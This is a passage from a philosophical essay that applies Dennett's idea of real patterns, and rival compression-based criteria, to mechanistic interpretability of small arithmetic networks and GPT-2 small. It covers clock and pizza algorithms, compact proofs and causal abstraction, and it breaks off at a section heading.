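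A block of twelve dots is enough to show how this works. A black dot is 1, a white dot is 0, and the other causes flip dots.

| | Dots | Differences from P | Differences from Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern P | 1 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Pattern Q | 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Data with causes B | 1 1 1 0 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Data with causes B′ | 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 0 0 | 5 | 1 |

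B flips one of the six dots where P and Q differ, and B′ flips five of them. Suppose the data contain 75 blocks, or 900 dots, and which of those six dots are flipped varies from block to block. Each pattern takes 40 bits to state, and the sender encodes errors using only how rare they are. With B, P is wrong at 75 dots and its description takes 412 bits, while Q is wrong at 375 dots and its description takes 922 bits, more than the 900-bit map. With B′ the totals are swapped, so P fails the test and Q passes.

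But Q is probably no longer bogus in the second experiment. If B′ had flipped five dots per block at random, the chance that all five would fall on the six dots that separate P from Q is 1 in 132 for a single block, and about 1 in 10¹⁵⁹ for all 75. So B′ must be tied to Q in some way, most likely because an experimenter chose it for that purpose. A and B′ together produce Q, so anyone who bets on Q in that set-up will make money. Dennett defined a real pattern as a pattern in some data, so his definition allows different data to contain different real patterns.

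The example does count against a more ambitious use of the test, which is to sort regularities in the data by cause. The best compression of the second data set describes what A and B′ do jointly, and we can't tell from it that A alone makes six black dots followed by six white ones. The test can also miss a cause altogether. If B′ flips half of all dots at random, A still operates but P saves no bits, as with the bar code in frame F.

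### Whether all patterns are real

Having rejected these criteria, McAllister concludes that all patterns are real. He also supports this conclusion by arguing that the world causes the whole of every measurement, so something in the world must cause each component into which we divide it. For any pattern S in the sea heights, however arbitrary, some subset of the factors acting on the water must determine how large S is, and S is evidence of that subset.

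This does not follow. If rain raises a pond by 7 centimetres, we can write 7 as 100 − 93, but nothing raised the pond by 100 centimetres or lowered it by 93. An arbitrary S is also just a list that somebody chose, so if the sea had been a metre higher everywhere, only the remainder would have changed. We learn about the sea from how much noise S leaves, but McAllister treats this as irrelevant.

His supporting evidence is better than the argument. If all patterns are real, then what one study discards as noise must be signal for another, and there are many such cases. Astrophysicists studying starlight ignored the absorption lines that ozone in the earth's atmosphere left in their spectra. In 2005 Elizabeth Griffin used those lines in old spectra to work out how ozone levels had changed during the twentieth century. Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson were investigating how satellites reflect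 radio waves when they found a background of microwaves, which cosmologists now interpret as a trace of the early universe. Small random voltages in a resistor are a nuisance in most experiments but can be used to measure temperature. In *Noise in the World*, the philosopher James Bogen gives the example of György Buzsáki, who draws conclusions about the brain by analysing the noise in electrical recordings instead of extracting a signal from it. *Causal inference from noise* (Climenhaga 2021) describes statistical methods for inferring causes from the noise in historical data.

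These cases show that a remainder treated as noise may contain further patterns, but not that every pattern in it is real. The ozone lines always fall at the same wavelengths, and the microwave background has almost the same strength in every direction, so both would easily pass Dennett's test. The resistor is slightly different because its temperature can be found from the typical size of the voltage fluctuations, so no one needs a list of the individual voltages. Dennett's reader who wants to know how much noise there is, but not where it falls, takes the same attitude.

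In the 2009 article, McAllister goes further and argues that the world contains all possible structures. We can tell structures apart only by the patterns they cause, so he takes distinct patterns as evidence of distinct structures. He denies that this is relativism, because all the structures are there for everyone and observers only choose which ones to attend to. In the 2026 chapter, he calls this further step a hunch and leaves open how many structures there are.

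### Ladyman and Ross: patterns that nothing simpler can replace

James Ladyman and Don Ross are structural realists, who hold that what exists, and what scientific theories describe, is structure rather than individual things. In *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), they wanted a definition of real patterns that would not admit a huge number of them or depend on how much noise an observer will tolerate. They require a real pattern to be projectible and to carry information about some data in an encoding of lower logical depth than the bit map. There must also be no real pattern of still lower depth that would allow a physically possible device to compute the same data.

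The logical depth of a string is the number of steps its shortest program takes to produce it. Both of Chaitin's examples, the repetitions of "01" and the coin tosses, are shallow because their programs do little more than print. A Game of Life grid after many ticks can be deep because a short program needs a long computation to reach it, so measuring steps instead of bits suits gliders quite well.

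McAllister objects that the phrase "physically possible device" relies on current physics, and so assumes part of what the patterns are supposed to reveal. Ladyman and Ross would probably deny that they have to start without physics. Stanford, Humphreys and colleagues (2010) report in *Protecting rainforest realism* that Ladyman and Ross see the point of metaphysics as fitting together separately established pieces of science. McAllister's requirement to start without physics makes sense for someone who wants to derive what exists from raw data alone, but they are not trying to do that.

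He also objects that their definition allows at most one real pattern per data set, because the most economical pattern disqualifies all the others, and that they give no reason to think only one pattern has a cause. This would be a serious fault, since the sea contains at least three patterns that oceanographers explain by different causes. But the definition disqualifies a pattern only if a device can compute the data from a simpler one. The ellipsoid is simpler than the map of hills and valleys, but it doesn't disqualify the map, because nobody can compute the height of the sea at Iceland from the ellipsoid.

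### Suñé and Martínez: information that no simpler pattern supplies

The definition may let in too many patterns, as Suñé and Martínez argue in *Real patterns and indispensability*. They use Kolmogorov complexity instead of logical depth. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string S, written K(S), is the length of the shortest program that produces S. The conditional complexity K(S|T) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when given another string T as input. If S is a recording of a conversation and T is a library of speech statistics, K(S|T) will often be smaller than K(S). The difference, K(S) − K(S|T), is the information that T carries about S.

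Their counterexample starts from three random strings, A₁, A₂ and A₃, of 200 megabytes each. Joined together they form A, and two copies of A form the 1,200-megabyte data set D. The shortest program for D has to contain A once, so K(D) is about 600 megabytes. A researcher who has discovered only that A₁ occurs twice has found something real about D, and with A₁ as input the program shrinks to about 400 megabytes. The string Q, which consists of A₁ followed by 200 megabytes of unrelated random digits, shortens the program by as much as A₁ does. Ladyman and Ross would exclude Q only if some simpler string sufficed to reproduce all of D. Such a string would need about 600 megabytes and Q has only 400, so Q counts as real although half of it is unrelated to D.

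Suñé and Martínez propose a different test. A pattern Q that carries information about D is dispensable if there is another pattern P for which

K(D|P, Q) = K(D|P) and K(P) < K(Q).

The equation means that someone who already has P cannot shorten the program further by adding Q. The inequality means that P is simpler than Q. A pattern is real if, for at least one data set, it carries information and is not dispensable. The padded string Q fails because A₁ supplies the same information in half the length. A₁ passes because the full string A, which carries all the information that A₁ does and more, is longer.

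By this test, the ellipsoid, the hills and the local differences are all real, because each adds information that the others lack. Jones's and Brown's patterns are also real, since Brown learns more about the dots from his, while Jones's is simpler. A pattern can also pass the test if it covers only a small part of the data, which according to Suñé and Martínez is the normal case in science. For example, geneticists study stretches of DNA in which the letter C is followed by G unusually often, although knowing where these stretches lie is far from enough to reconstruct a genome.

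Conditional complexity can also be used to reply to McAllister. Any arbitrary list can be one term of a sum that equals the sea heights, just as 100 can be one term of a sum that equals 7. But having the list does not shorten the shortest program that outputs the sea heights, so the list carries no information about them. The first half of the test, which checks whether a pattern carries information about the data, therefore excludes nearly all of McAllister's infinitely many patterns. The second half excludes padded versions of the rest.

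Nobody can prove that a program for a long string is the shortest possible, so researchers have to use the shortest one they can find. Suñé and Martínez also admit that any random string becomes a real pattern if someone builds a data set from two copies of it. They reply that the data must come from actual research, but they leave others to decide what qualifies. This matters for neural networks because researchers often write the test sentences or sums themselves.

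### Deliberately varying the noise

Like Dennett's test, the conditional complexity test does not account for causes. Q is an informative and indispensable pattern when B′ is operating. An experimenter who can change the noise can learn more.

Suppose A stays fixed while the other causes flip a new random quarter of the dots in each run. P is then wrong about 25 per cent of the time in every run, and Q about 50 per cent, which is no better than chance. Q fits well only with the specially chosen B′. If the experimenter switches A off and leaves B′ running, every dot starts out white and Q's error rate jumps from 8 per cent to about 50 per cent, which shows that B′ was not producing Q by itself. Without B′, A produces P perfectly.

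In *Autonomous patterns and scientific realism*, Brading agrees with McAllister that all patterns are compatible with the data, but calls this trivial. She finds it substantive that some patterns are robust, meaning that we can reproduce them and reach them by several different procedures. She compares this to Newton's first law. We can treat any body as moving freely and then invent forces to explain how everything else moves, but it is a substantial fact about the world that some choices make simple force laws work.

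In *Patterns All The Way Up*, Ladyman has a similar requirement, which he calls triangulation. Scientists accept an object when it shows up in several kinds of measurement and at several scales. The physicist Henri Poincaré accepted that atoms exist after very different experiments gave matching values for Avogadro's number, which fixes how many atoms are in a given amount of substance. Ladyman thinks the Game of Life is misleading in this respect, because a glider can be identified only by looking at the cells.

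A pattern that survives changes in the noise has a better claim in one specific sense: its survival is evidence that it depends on something separate from the causes that varied. The ellipsoid, unlike a storm wave, looks the same in calm and stormy weather, but the wave is just as real. Such tests should matter a great deal to a realist who wants a distinct mechanism behind a pattern, and less to someone who only wants to predict the data in front of them.

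Robustness also does not single out one correct set of patterns. Brading accepts that different patterns are robust in different contexts and relative to different interests, and she does not think a theory's success shows that it has found the unique structure of the world.

### Real for a purpose

McAllister now thinks that scientists' purposes decide only which patterns they study, not which are real. He once held something close to the view that a pattern is real only for a purpose. In *Phenomena and patterns in data sets* (1997), he argued that phenomena, the stable features of the world that theories are meant to explain, are relative to investigators, each of whom may stipulate which patterns count as phenomena.

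Ladyman gives purposes a larger role, but he says the world also limits which descriptions will work. He quotes the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who defined a particle as a body so small that, for the purposes of the investigation, the distances between its parts do not matter. A planet can therefore be a particle. But no purpose, Ladyman says, makes classical mechanics useful for describing electrons. Similarly, the number of tectonic plates depends on how geologists define a plate, yet everyone agrees about the major ones.

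Ladyman is a realist, but he does not expect patterns to be exact. The ideal gas laws describe some 10²³ degrees of freedom (independent ways in which the gas's parts can vary) with three quantities. They hold only approximately, and only if the volume changes slowly. He regards this as normal because scientific patterns are lossy, meaning that we can recover what the underlying system does from them only approximately or probabilistically. He does insist that they be indispensable to generalizations that predict and explain. In Stanford and colleagues, Kyle Stanford responds sceptically to the claim about explanation. In his view, saying that a theory predicts new phenomena because it describes relations that also hold in untested cases merely restates the success that this was supposed to explain.

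Calling a pattern "real for a purpose" clarifies the claim that it is real if the purpose only settles which data the pattern has to cover and how much error is acceptable. It would be a retreat from that claim if the purpose decided whether the pattern holds, but wanting the sea to be a perfect sphere does not save any bits. Someone calculating a satellite's path can use the ellipsoid and ignore 20 centimetres at Panama, whereas someone setting up a tide gauge there cannot. They are asking about different data, and how well the ellipsoid fits the data is a matter of fact in each case. A claim that a network adds by rotation also needs to specify the data and the acceptable error, starting with whether it concerns the network's answers or its activations.

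## Small networks trained on arithmetic: whether a shorter description explains

GPT-J is too large for anyone to check the rotation description against everything the model computes. Researchers have almost completely reverse-engineered much smaller networks that only add. Several descriptions of these networks now exist, all far shorter than a list of activations, but they conflict on how the networks compute their answers.

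### Addition by trigonometry

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a small relative of the networks behind language models, to add modulo 113. Adding modulo 113 means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. At first it memorized the answers for these pairs and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call such a late jump grokking.

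Nanda and colleagues found that the network had learned to add using trigonometry. A reader can follow the method by hand for a small sum such as 5 + 4 modulo 7, which is 2.

1. The network places each number a on a circle, at the point with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w = 2πk/7, and the whole number k, called the frequency, sets how often the numbers wind around the circle. With k = 1, w is 51.4 degrees. The number 5 is then at 257.1 degrees, with coordinates (−0.22, −0.97), and 4 is at 205.7 degrees, with coordinates (−0.90, −0.43).
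2. It combines the two points using the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb). The result is (−0.22, 0.97), which is the position of 2.
3. It gives every candidate answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for the others.
4. It does the same at other frequencies and adds up the scores. The total is called the logit, and the candidate with the highest logit wins.

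| Candidate answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 0 and 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 and 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough in principle, but it gives 2 a lead of only 0.38 over its neighbours, and modulo 113 the lead would be 0.0015. With several frequencies, the waves add up at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined most closely used five frequencies, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

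The network produces 113 logits for each of the 12,769 sums, or about 1.4 million numbers. A formula with five adjustable coefficients, one for each frequency, accounts for 95 per cent of their variance. If we assume that the errors follow a bell curve, reducing the variance to a twentieth saves ½ log₂ 20, or about 2.2, bits per number, which is roughly 3 million bits in total. The formula is therefore a real pattern in the logits by a very wide margin.

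The remaining 5 per cent is noise relative to this pattern, and it does not help the network add. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the logits with the formula's values, the loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The loss measures how far the network falls short of certainty in the right answer, so the formula does slightly better than the network it describes. Performance fell to chance when they removed the five frequencies from the network, but improved slightly when they removed all the others.

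### A clock, a pizza and one algorithm for both

*The Clock and the Pizza* calls this procedure the clock and describes an alternative, the pizza, which also places the numbers on a circle but then averages the two points. The midpoint between 5 and 4 lies at an angle of 231.4 degrees. Doubling this angle gives 462.9 degrees, which is the position of 2. All pairs that add up to 2 have their midpoints on the same line through the centre, and the regions around such lines look like slices of pizza. The clock has to multiply coordinates of a by coordinates of b, which attention can do, while the pizza needs only sums and absolute values, which the feed-forward part can easily compute.

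The pizza has a characteristic weakness. The numbers 3 and 6 also add up to 2 modulo 7, but they are almost opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is only 0.22 from the centre, compared with 0.90 for 5 and 4. The scores shrink in proportion:

pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

When k = 2, the points for 3 and 6 are close together and their midpoint is 0.90 from the centre, so a network with several circles can use some circles to handle pairs that others handle poorly.

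*The Clock and the Pizza* tested for this weakness in networks that add modulo 59. In one of them, the researchers had fixed the attention so that it could not multiply. This network got 32.8 per cent of sums right when reduced to a single circle, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as the pizza formula predicts. With three circles, it got 91.4 per cent right. The accuracy of a network with ordinary attention did not depend on a − b in this way.

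Both formulas describe real patterns in the logits of the network with fixed attention. After the researchers isolated one circle, the clock formula accounted for about 75 per cent of the variance in its 205,379 logits and the pizza formula for about 99 per cent. By the same conversion as before, the clock formula saves about 1 bit per logit and the pizza formula about 3.5, for totals of roughly 208,000 and 712,000 bits. So a researcher who knew only the clock formula could show that it easily passes Dennett's test and still be wrong about how this network adds.

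McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one more abstract algorithm. They model this algorithm on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which gives a way to identify a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a group of candidates, called a coset, and only 10 is in both groups.

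A prime such as 113 has no smaller factors to divide by, but a looser version of the method still works. In the table for 5 + 4, the frequency k = 1 gives positive scores to 1, 2 and 3, k = 2 to 2, 5 and 6, and k = 3 to 0, 2 and 4. Only 2 is in all three groups. McCracken and colleagues call such groups approximate cosets. They prove that if frequencies are chosen at random, a number proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is very likely to be enough to separate the right answer clearly from the rest. The number of frequencies they counted in clocks, pizzas and simpler networks without attention grew roughly logarithmically with the modulus.

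The researchers originally expected to find the exact theorem in networks whose modulus has factors. They loosened this hypothesis because those networks often learned only one frequency that fitted the theorem, alongside others that did not. The looser version still makes a definite prediction about the number of frequencies, and that prediction could have turned out false. This counts against the suspicion that they loosened the hypothesis until it fitted everything.

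According to Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, networks with ordinary attention do not use the clock. They downloaded the network that *The Clock and the Pizza* had published as a clock and examined the inputs to its neurons. For a single frequency, these inputs lay almost entirely on a flat disc, as they would in a pizza, whereas a clock would put them on the rim. They found the same in hundreds of newly trained networks. They also prove that the clock cannot occur if each neuron's input is a wave in a plus a wave in b and the shifts of the two waves follow the same distribution. The two published networks therefore share the step that was supposed to distinguish them, but their logits still follow different patterns. On a scale where 0 means that the right answer's logit depends only on a − b, *The Clock and the Pizza*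 put the pizza at 0.17 and the supposed clock at 0.85.

Most of these descriptions can be true together. "It adds modulo 113" describes the network's answers. The approximate-coset description adds that the network uses a few frequencies to narrow down the candidates, and the disc description adds how it combines the two numbers at each frequency. Each supplies information that the simpler ones lack, so all three are real patterns by Suñé and Martínez's test, and none is the one correct level. The clock and pizza descriptions conflict only over the intermediate step. Even if the clock is wrong about that step, Nanda and colleagues' formula still fits the logits.

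A network with no simple description at one level may still have one at another. In earlier work, networks that learned to multiply modulo a prime seemed to need every frequency, which suggested a much less intelligible method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the choice of description language. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 4 = 3⁴ and 5 = 3⁵, multiplying 4 by 5 means adding the exponents, which gives 3⁹, or 6. If we arrange the numbers by exponent instead of by size, multiplication becomes addition around a circle, and a few frequencies suffice again.

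### How short a proof an explanation allows

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) test an explanation by using it to prove how accurate a network is. Running the network on every possible input also establishes its accuracy, but this takes a great deal of computation. Someone who understands the network should be able to prove nearly as much with less computation.

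Gross and colleagues trained networks to read K numbers and output the largest, a task called max-of-K. In the main experiment, K was 4 and the numbers ran from 0 to 63, so there were about 16.8 million possible inputs. They trained 151 networks, each with a single attention head and no feed-forward part, from different random starting points. On average, the networks got 99.92 per cent of inputs right.

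The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention, relative to the others, by about 3.4. On the input 62, 62, 63, 62, the 63 gets about 53 per cent of the attention, slightly more than the three 62s together, so the network outputs 63.

Each proof has two parts. One is a general argument that holds for any network of this design. The other is a calculation on the weights of a particular network, which yields a percentage that its accuracy cannot fall below. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation, and its tightness by dividing the guaranteed accuracy by the true accuracy. They also estimated how many free parameters each proof leaves unexplained. They wrote 102 proof strategies and ran them on all 151 networks. Four of them show the pattern:

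| Proof strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Use the whole explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| The same, without a trick for bounding sums | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |

The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first and loses less than five percentage points. It relies on the head taking a weighted average of what it reads. Because of this, if the network correctly handles every relevant input with at most three different numbers, it must also correctly handle those that mix more.

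Proof length counts steps rather than bits, so it is closer to the computation saved by tracking gliders than to the number of bits needed to list the errors in a bar code. But the trade-off is similar. The third proof guarantees 70 per cent for networks that are almost always right, and the missing 30 points are due to what the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues also found that, among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be better for networks that the explanation fitted more closely. However, the last two proofs in the table use the same explanation and are about equally long, yet one guarantees twice as much because it uses a better method of bounding sums, so a weak guarantee may reflect a poor proof rather than a poor explanation.

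Gross and colleagues could not shorten the proofs much further because of structureless noise. The attention pattern comes from multiplying several matrices (tables of weights). In the product, one simple pattern, attention increasing with the size of the number, is about 620 times as strong as the next. Replacing the whole product with this pattern causes little error. Simplifying each matrix separately would save more work but make the guarantee worthless. The actual errors stay small, but the guarantee has to hold even if they combine in the worst possible way.

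Worst-case error bounds can grow much faster than the usual error. A hundred errors of size 1 with random signs usually add up to about 10, but a proof that ignores the signs must allow for 100. If a second step adds up a hundred such totals, the usual error is about 100 and the allowance is 10,000. Checking every sign would fix this but make the proof long again. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case proofs with arguments about typical cases, which would no longer be guarantees. Such arguments would resemble the description "bar code with 25% noise", which gives only the amount of noise.

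Later work has not solved this problem for large networks. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to build a proof automatically from a feature dictionary, a list of features that a separate program extracts from a network. The guarantee gives some useful information about a single feed-forward layer but none about a whole model. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) looks for smaller sets of parts that provably agree with a vision network throughout a region of similar inputs, which is a more modest goal than proving how accurate the network is overall.

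Proofs may already help researchers choose between rival explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, recall that two research groups proposed contradictory mechanisms for the same small network, and the two looked equally valid. Wu and colleagues, who pointed out the conflict, then developed a more detailed explanation of such networks. According to *Interactions between crosscoder features*, this explanation gave a tighter guarantee for a proof of the same length.

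### Compression as understanding

The idea behind these proofs is that understanding something means being able to compress it. The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld defended a view of this kind in 2019, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) apply it to neural networks in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. In their version, we understand a phenomenon if we have an explanation that condenses our observations enough for us to reproduce them or predict new ones. On this view, there is nothing to understand in purely random observations.

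The adding networks make Wilkenfeld's view attractive. Someone who has memorized 12,769 sums knows a lot but understands little, while someone who knows the rule can work out any of them. Writing out the answers takes about 87,000 bits, and stating the rule takes a few dozen. If Wilkenfeld is right, finding a real pattern in Dennett's sense is already a step toward understanding.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not think compression is sufficient for explanation. A zip file is much shorter than the original, but it is not obviously easier to understand. They call an explanation behaviorally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations layer by layer. The circle of twelve months is behaviorally faithful to Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers, but it isn't explanatorily faithful, because the model first adds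 in base 10.

In *Evaluating Explanations*, they propose a list of explanatory virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. These include accuracy, simplicity, success with new data, and unification, which means accounting for many things at once. One virtue, being hard to vary, comes from the physicist David Deutsch and has a close connection with description length. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation E hard to vary if no small change to it increases

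log Acc(E) − k(E),

where Acc(E) is the probability that E gives to the observed data and k(E) is the complexity of E. If we measure both in bits, −log₂ Acc(E) is the cost of listing the data with the help of E, and k(E) is the cost of stating E. The formula is then the two-part description length with its sign reversed. A hard-to-vary explanation is one whose description length no small change would reduce.

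Ayonrinde and Jaburi require any mechanistic explanation, whatever its virtues, to identify a chain of causes inside the network. They give the example of clustering, which sorts inputs into groups and treats one member of each group as typical of the rest. Clustering condenses a network's behavior and makes testable predictions, but it identifies no causes. They rate compact proofs well overall, but note that nobody knows how to apply them to much larger networks.

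### The barometer and the adding rule

Philosophers of science often use the barometer to show that something can predict an event without explaining it. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 days in a weather record were stormy. Listing the stormy days takes about 469 bits. A barometer fell before 90 of them and before 10 calm days, so the rule "a fall means a storm" is wrong on 20 days. For someone who already has the barometer readings, listing those 20 days takes about 141 bits. The rule therefore shortens the description by more than 300 bits, not counting the few dozen needed to state it. The rule is also projectible, since people rely on barometers every day.

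But the falling barometer needle does not explain the storm. Both result from a drop in air pressure, and pushing the needle down by hand does not bring rain. A rule about air pressure would be about as short and accurate as the needle rule, so we cannot use description length to determine which rule names the cause. The needle rule is also hard to vary, since small changes would only make it worse, so that criterion does not identify the cause either.

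Dennett could reply that the needle would not predict storms so well unless some cause connected them. This is a fair defence of his footnote about causal powers if the footnote means that a predictive pattern is evidence of a cause somewhere, but such a pattern does not necessarily identify the cause.

"It adds modulo 113" is a similar rule for the network that Nanda and colleagues trained. It predicts nearly all the answers, but it would do so equally well if the network used the clock algorithm, the pizza algorithm or a complete table of sums. Unlike the needle rule, it refers to causes of the answer, namely the inputs, so changing 5 to 6 changes the answer as the rule predicts. The rule can therefore explain why the network answered 7 rather than 8. But it describes no cause inside the network, and it cannot predict that removing five frequencies will reduce performance to chance.

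### Interventions, generality and why-questions

The first requirement to add to compression is therefore support for interventions, which means that the description must predict what happens when someone changes the things it mentions. The pizza formula meets this requirement when it predicts which sums a network will get wrong with only one circle left. Researchers can also test a description by swapping part of a network's internal state between two inputs. A failed test is informative even when the description fits the undisturbed network very well, as the needle rule fits the weather.

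We can meet this requirement without describing every layer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's test of explanatory faithfulness compares the steps of an explanation with the activations at each layer. Approximate cosets can't pass it by themselves, because they don't specify how a network computes them. They still support interventions, since adding or removing frequencies should change how far the right answer stands out. If we judged explanations only by detailed agreement, we would reject the most unifying description available, even though Ayonrinde and Jaburi want more unification.

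An explanation also has to hold beyond the cases it was based on. While the network was still memorizing, "it adds modulo 113" perfectly and very briefly described its answers to the training sums, but failed for most other sums. An explanation can also apply to other networks. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the circular arrangement of numbers as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. The frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, however, are specific to one network.

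An explanation answers a why-question, and different why-questions call for different levels of description. If someone asks why a network with a single circle gets a particular pair of numbers wrong, the answer is that the two numbers lie almost opposite each other on the circle. If someone asks why networks of such different designs can all work with so few frequencies, the pizza algorithm is too specific an answer, and the relevant one is that a logarithmic number of frequencies is enough. As with the sea heights, the user's aims determine only which question is asked, and whether an answer is true depends on the network.

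A description can support interventions and hold for many networks without answering every question about them. Networks with one layer of neurons learn every available frequency if each number switches on its own input. McCracken and colleagues found that adding another layer, or letting the network learn its own representation of the numbers, reduces this to a handful of frequencies. They can reliably produce this change, but they say they do not know why it happens, and they leave open whether the network is learning something that no one has yet noticed.

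## A language model doing simple tasks: reading an intervention score as a noise level

Researchers can measure how well a description predicts the effects of changes inside a network, and the score is usually below 100 per cent. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ask how to interpret such a score. If an algorithm correctly predicts the results of 70 per cent of the experiments on a network, it may be mostly right about the network or completely misleading, depending largely on which experiments it gets wrong.

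### Swapping part of a sum

Pîslar and colleagues worked with GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers. They trained it further on sums of three numbers from 1 to 10, until it got all 1,000 possible sums right. The model might add the first two numbers and then the third, the last two and then the first, or all three at once.

To find out, an experimenter runs the model on two inputs, called the base and the source. Let the base be 4 + 2 + 8 and the source 3 + 9 + 7. Suppose that after a certain layer, one part of the hidden state stands for the sum of the first two numbers. This part then represents 6 on the base and 12 on the source. The experimenter runs the base again but replaces this part with the state it had on the source. If the hypothesis is right, the model now adds 12 and 8 and answers 20, which is the right answer to neither input. This procedure is an interchange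 intervention. (Pîslar and colleagues use the same numbers, but they give 3 + 9 as 11 and so arrive at 19.)

Other hypotheses about the swapped part lead to other predictions:

| What the swapped part stands for | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| The first number | 3 + 2 + 8 = 13 |
| The second number | 4 + 9 + 8 = 21 |
| The third number | 4 + 2 + 7 = 13 |
| The sum of the first two | 12 + 8 = 20 |
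| The sum of the last two | 4 + 16 = 20 |
| The sum of the first and third | 10 + 2 = 12 |
| The sum of all three | 19 |

The experimenter could not tell from an answer of 20 whether the language model adds the first two numbers or the last two, and so has to repeat the intervention with many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these interventions whose outcome the high-level model predicts correctly.

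### Exact and approximate abstraction

The theory behind this score is causal abstraction, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, set out in general form. They treat both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for each variable that computes its value from the others, and an intervention overrides some of these rules. The algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network if, for every permitted intervention i,

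τ(L after i) = H after ω(i)

Here L is the network and H is the algorithm. The map τ translates a state of the network into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates an intervention on the network into one on the algorithm. We can intervene on the network and translate the result, or translate the intervention and carry it out on the algorithm. In an exact abstraction, both procedures always give the same values.

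Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand for which this is true. The network takes two pairs of shapes and outputs whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching shapes or neither does. The algorithm checks whether the shapes in each pair match, then compares the two results. There are 81 possible inputs and more than half a million ways to set the two intermediate results from other inputs. The network and the algorithm agreed on all of them.

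Trained networks rarely do so well, so Geiger and colleagues also define approximate abstraction. It requires three choices: a function that measures how similar the translated network state is to the algorithm's state, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic, such as the average, that combines the similarity scores into one number. The algorithm is an approximate abstraction of the network if this number meets a chosen cutoff.

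The paper's example is a crude adder that works only with multiples of 10. It treats 17 + 25 as 10 + 20 and gets 30, although the true sum, 42, rounds down to 40. For 12 + 25 it also gets 30, which is correct because 37 rounds down to 30. The adder is 10 too low whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits. Its average error is therefore 4.5. Using the largest error as the statistic instead would give 10. We can't tell from either number that every error comes from a carry.

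Interchange intervention accuracy is the special case in which the similarity is 1 if the two outputs match and 0 if they don't, and the statistic is the average. If the base and the source are always the same input, the score reduces to ordinary accuracy. Geiger and colleagues do not set a general cutoff, because they think the right measure depends on the use. Safety may require a perfectly faithful description for some inputs, while errors matter less for others.

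### What interventions add to Dennett's criterion

Dennett's criterion applies to a fixed body of data. For GPT-2 small, the obvious data are the 1,000 sums and the model's answers to them. "Add the first two numbers, then the third" and "add the last two numbers, then the first" both describe these answers perfectly and take about the same number of bits to state, so compressing the answers can't show which is right about how the model computes them.

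The outcomes of interventions supply further data, to which the same criterion can be applied. With 1,000 possible bases and 1,000 possible sources, there are a million interventions on any one part of the hidden state. The answers range from 3 to 30, so listing one takes up to 4.8 bits and listing a million takes about 4.8 million. If a hypothesis predicts 90 per cent of the outcomes, correcting the rest takes about 0.94 million bits. Roughly half of these bits mark which predictions are wrong, and the other half give the model's actual answers.

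Neural network researchers are in an unusually good position to collect such data. As Geiger and colleagues point out, we can measure and change a network's activations with perfect precision, which nobody can do with the weather, a brain or an economy. An experimenter can therefore produce the cases that separate two hypotheses, rather than wait for them as Dennett's bettors had to wait for the next dot.

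However, the experimenter has to choose which part of the hidden state to swap before recording any outcomes. Someone who thinks the model adds the first two numbers first will usually swap a different part from someone who thinks it adds the last two first. Each hypothesis therefore has its own table of outcomes, so the two scores, unlike Jones's and Brown's, are not error rates for rival descriptions of the same data.

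### Where the sum forms in GPT-2 small

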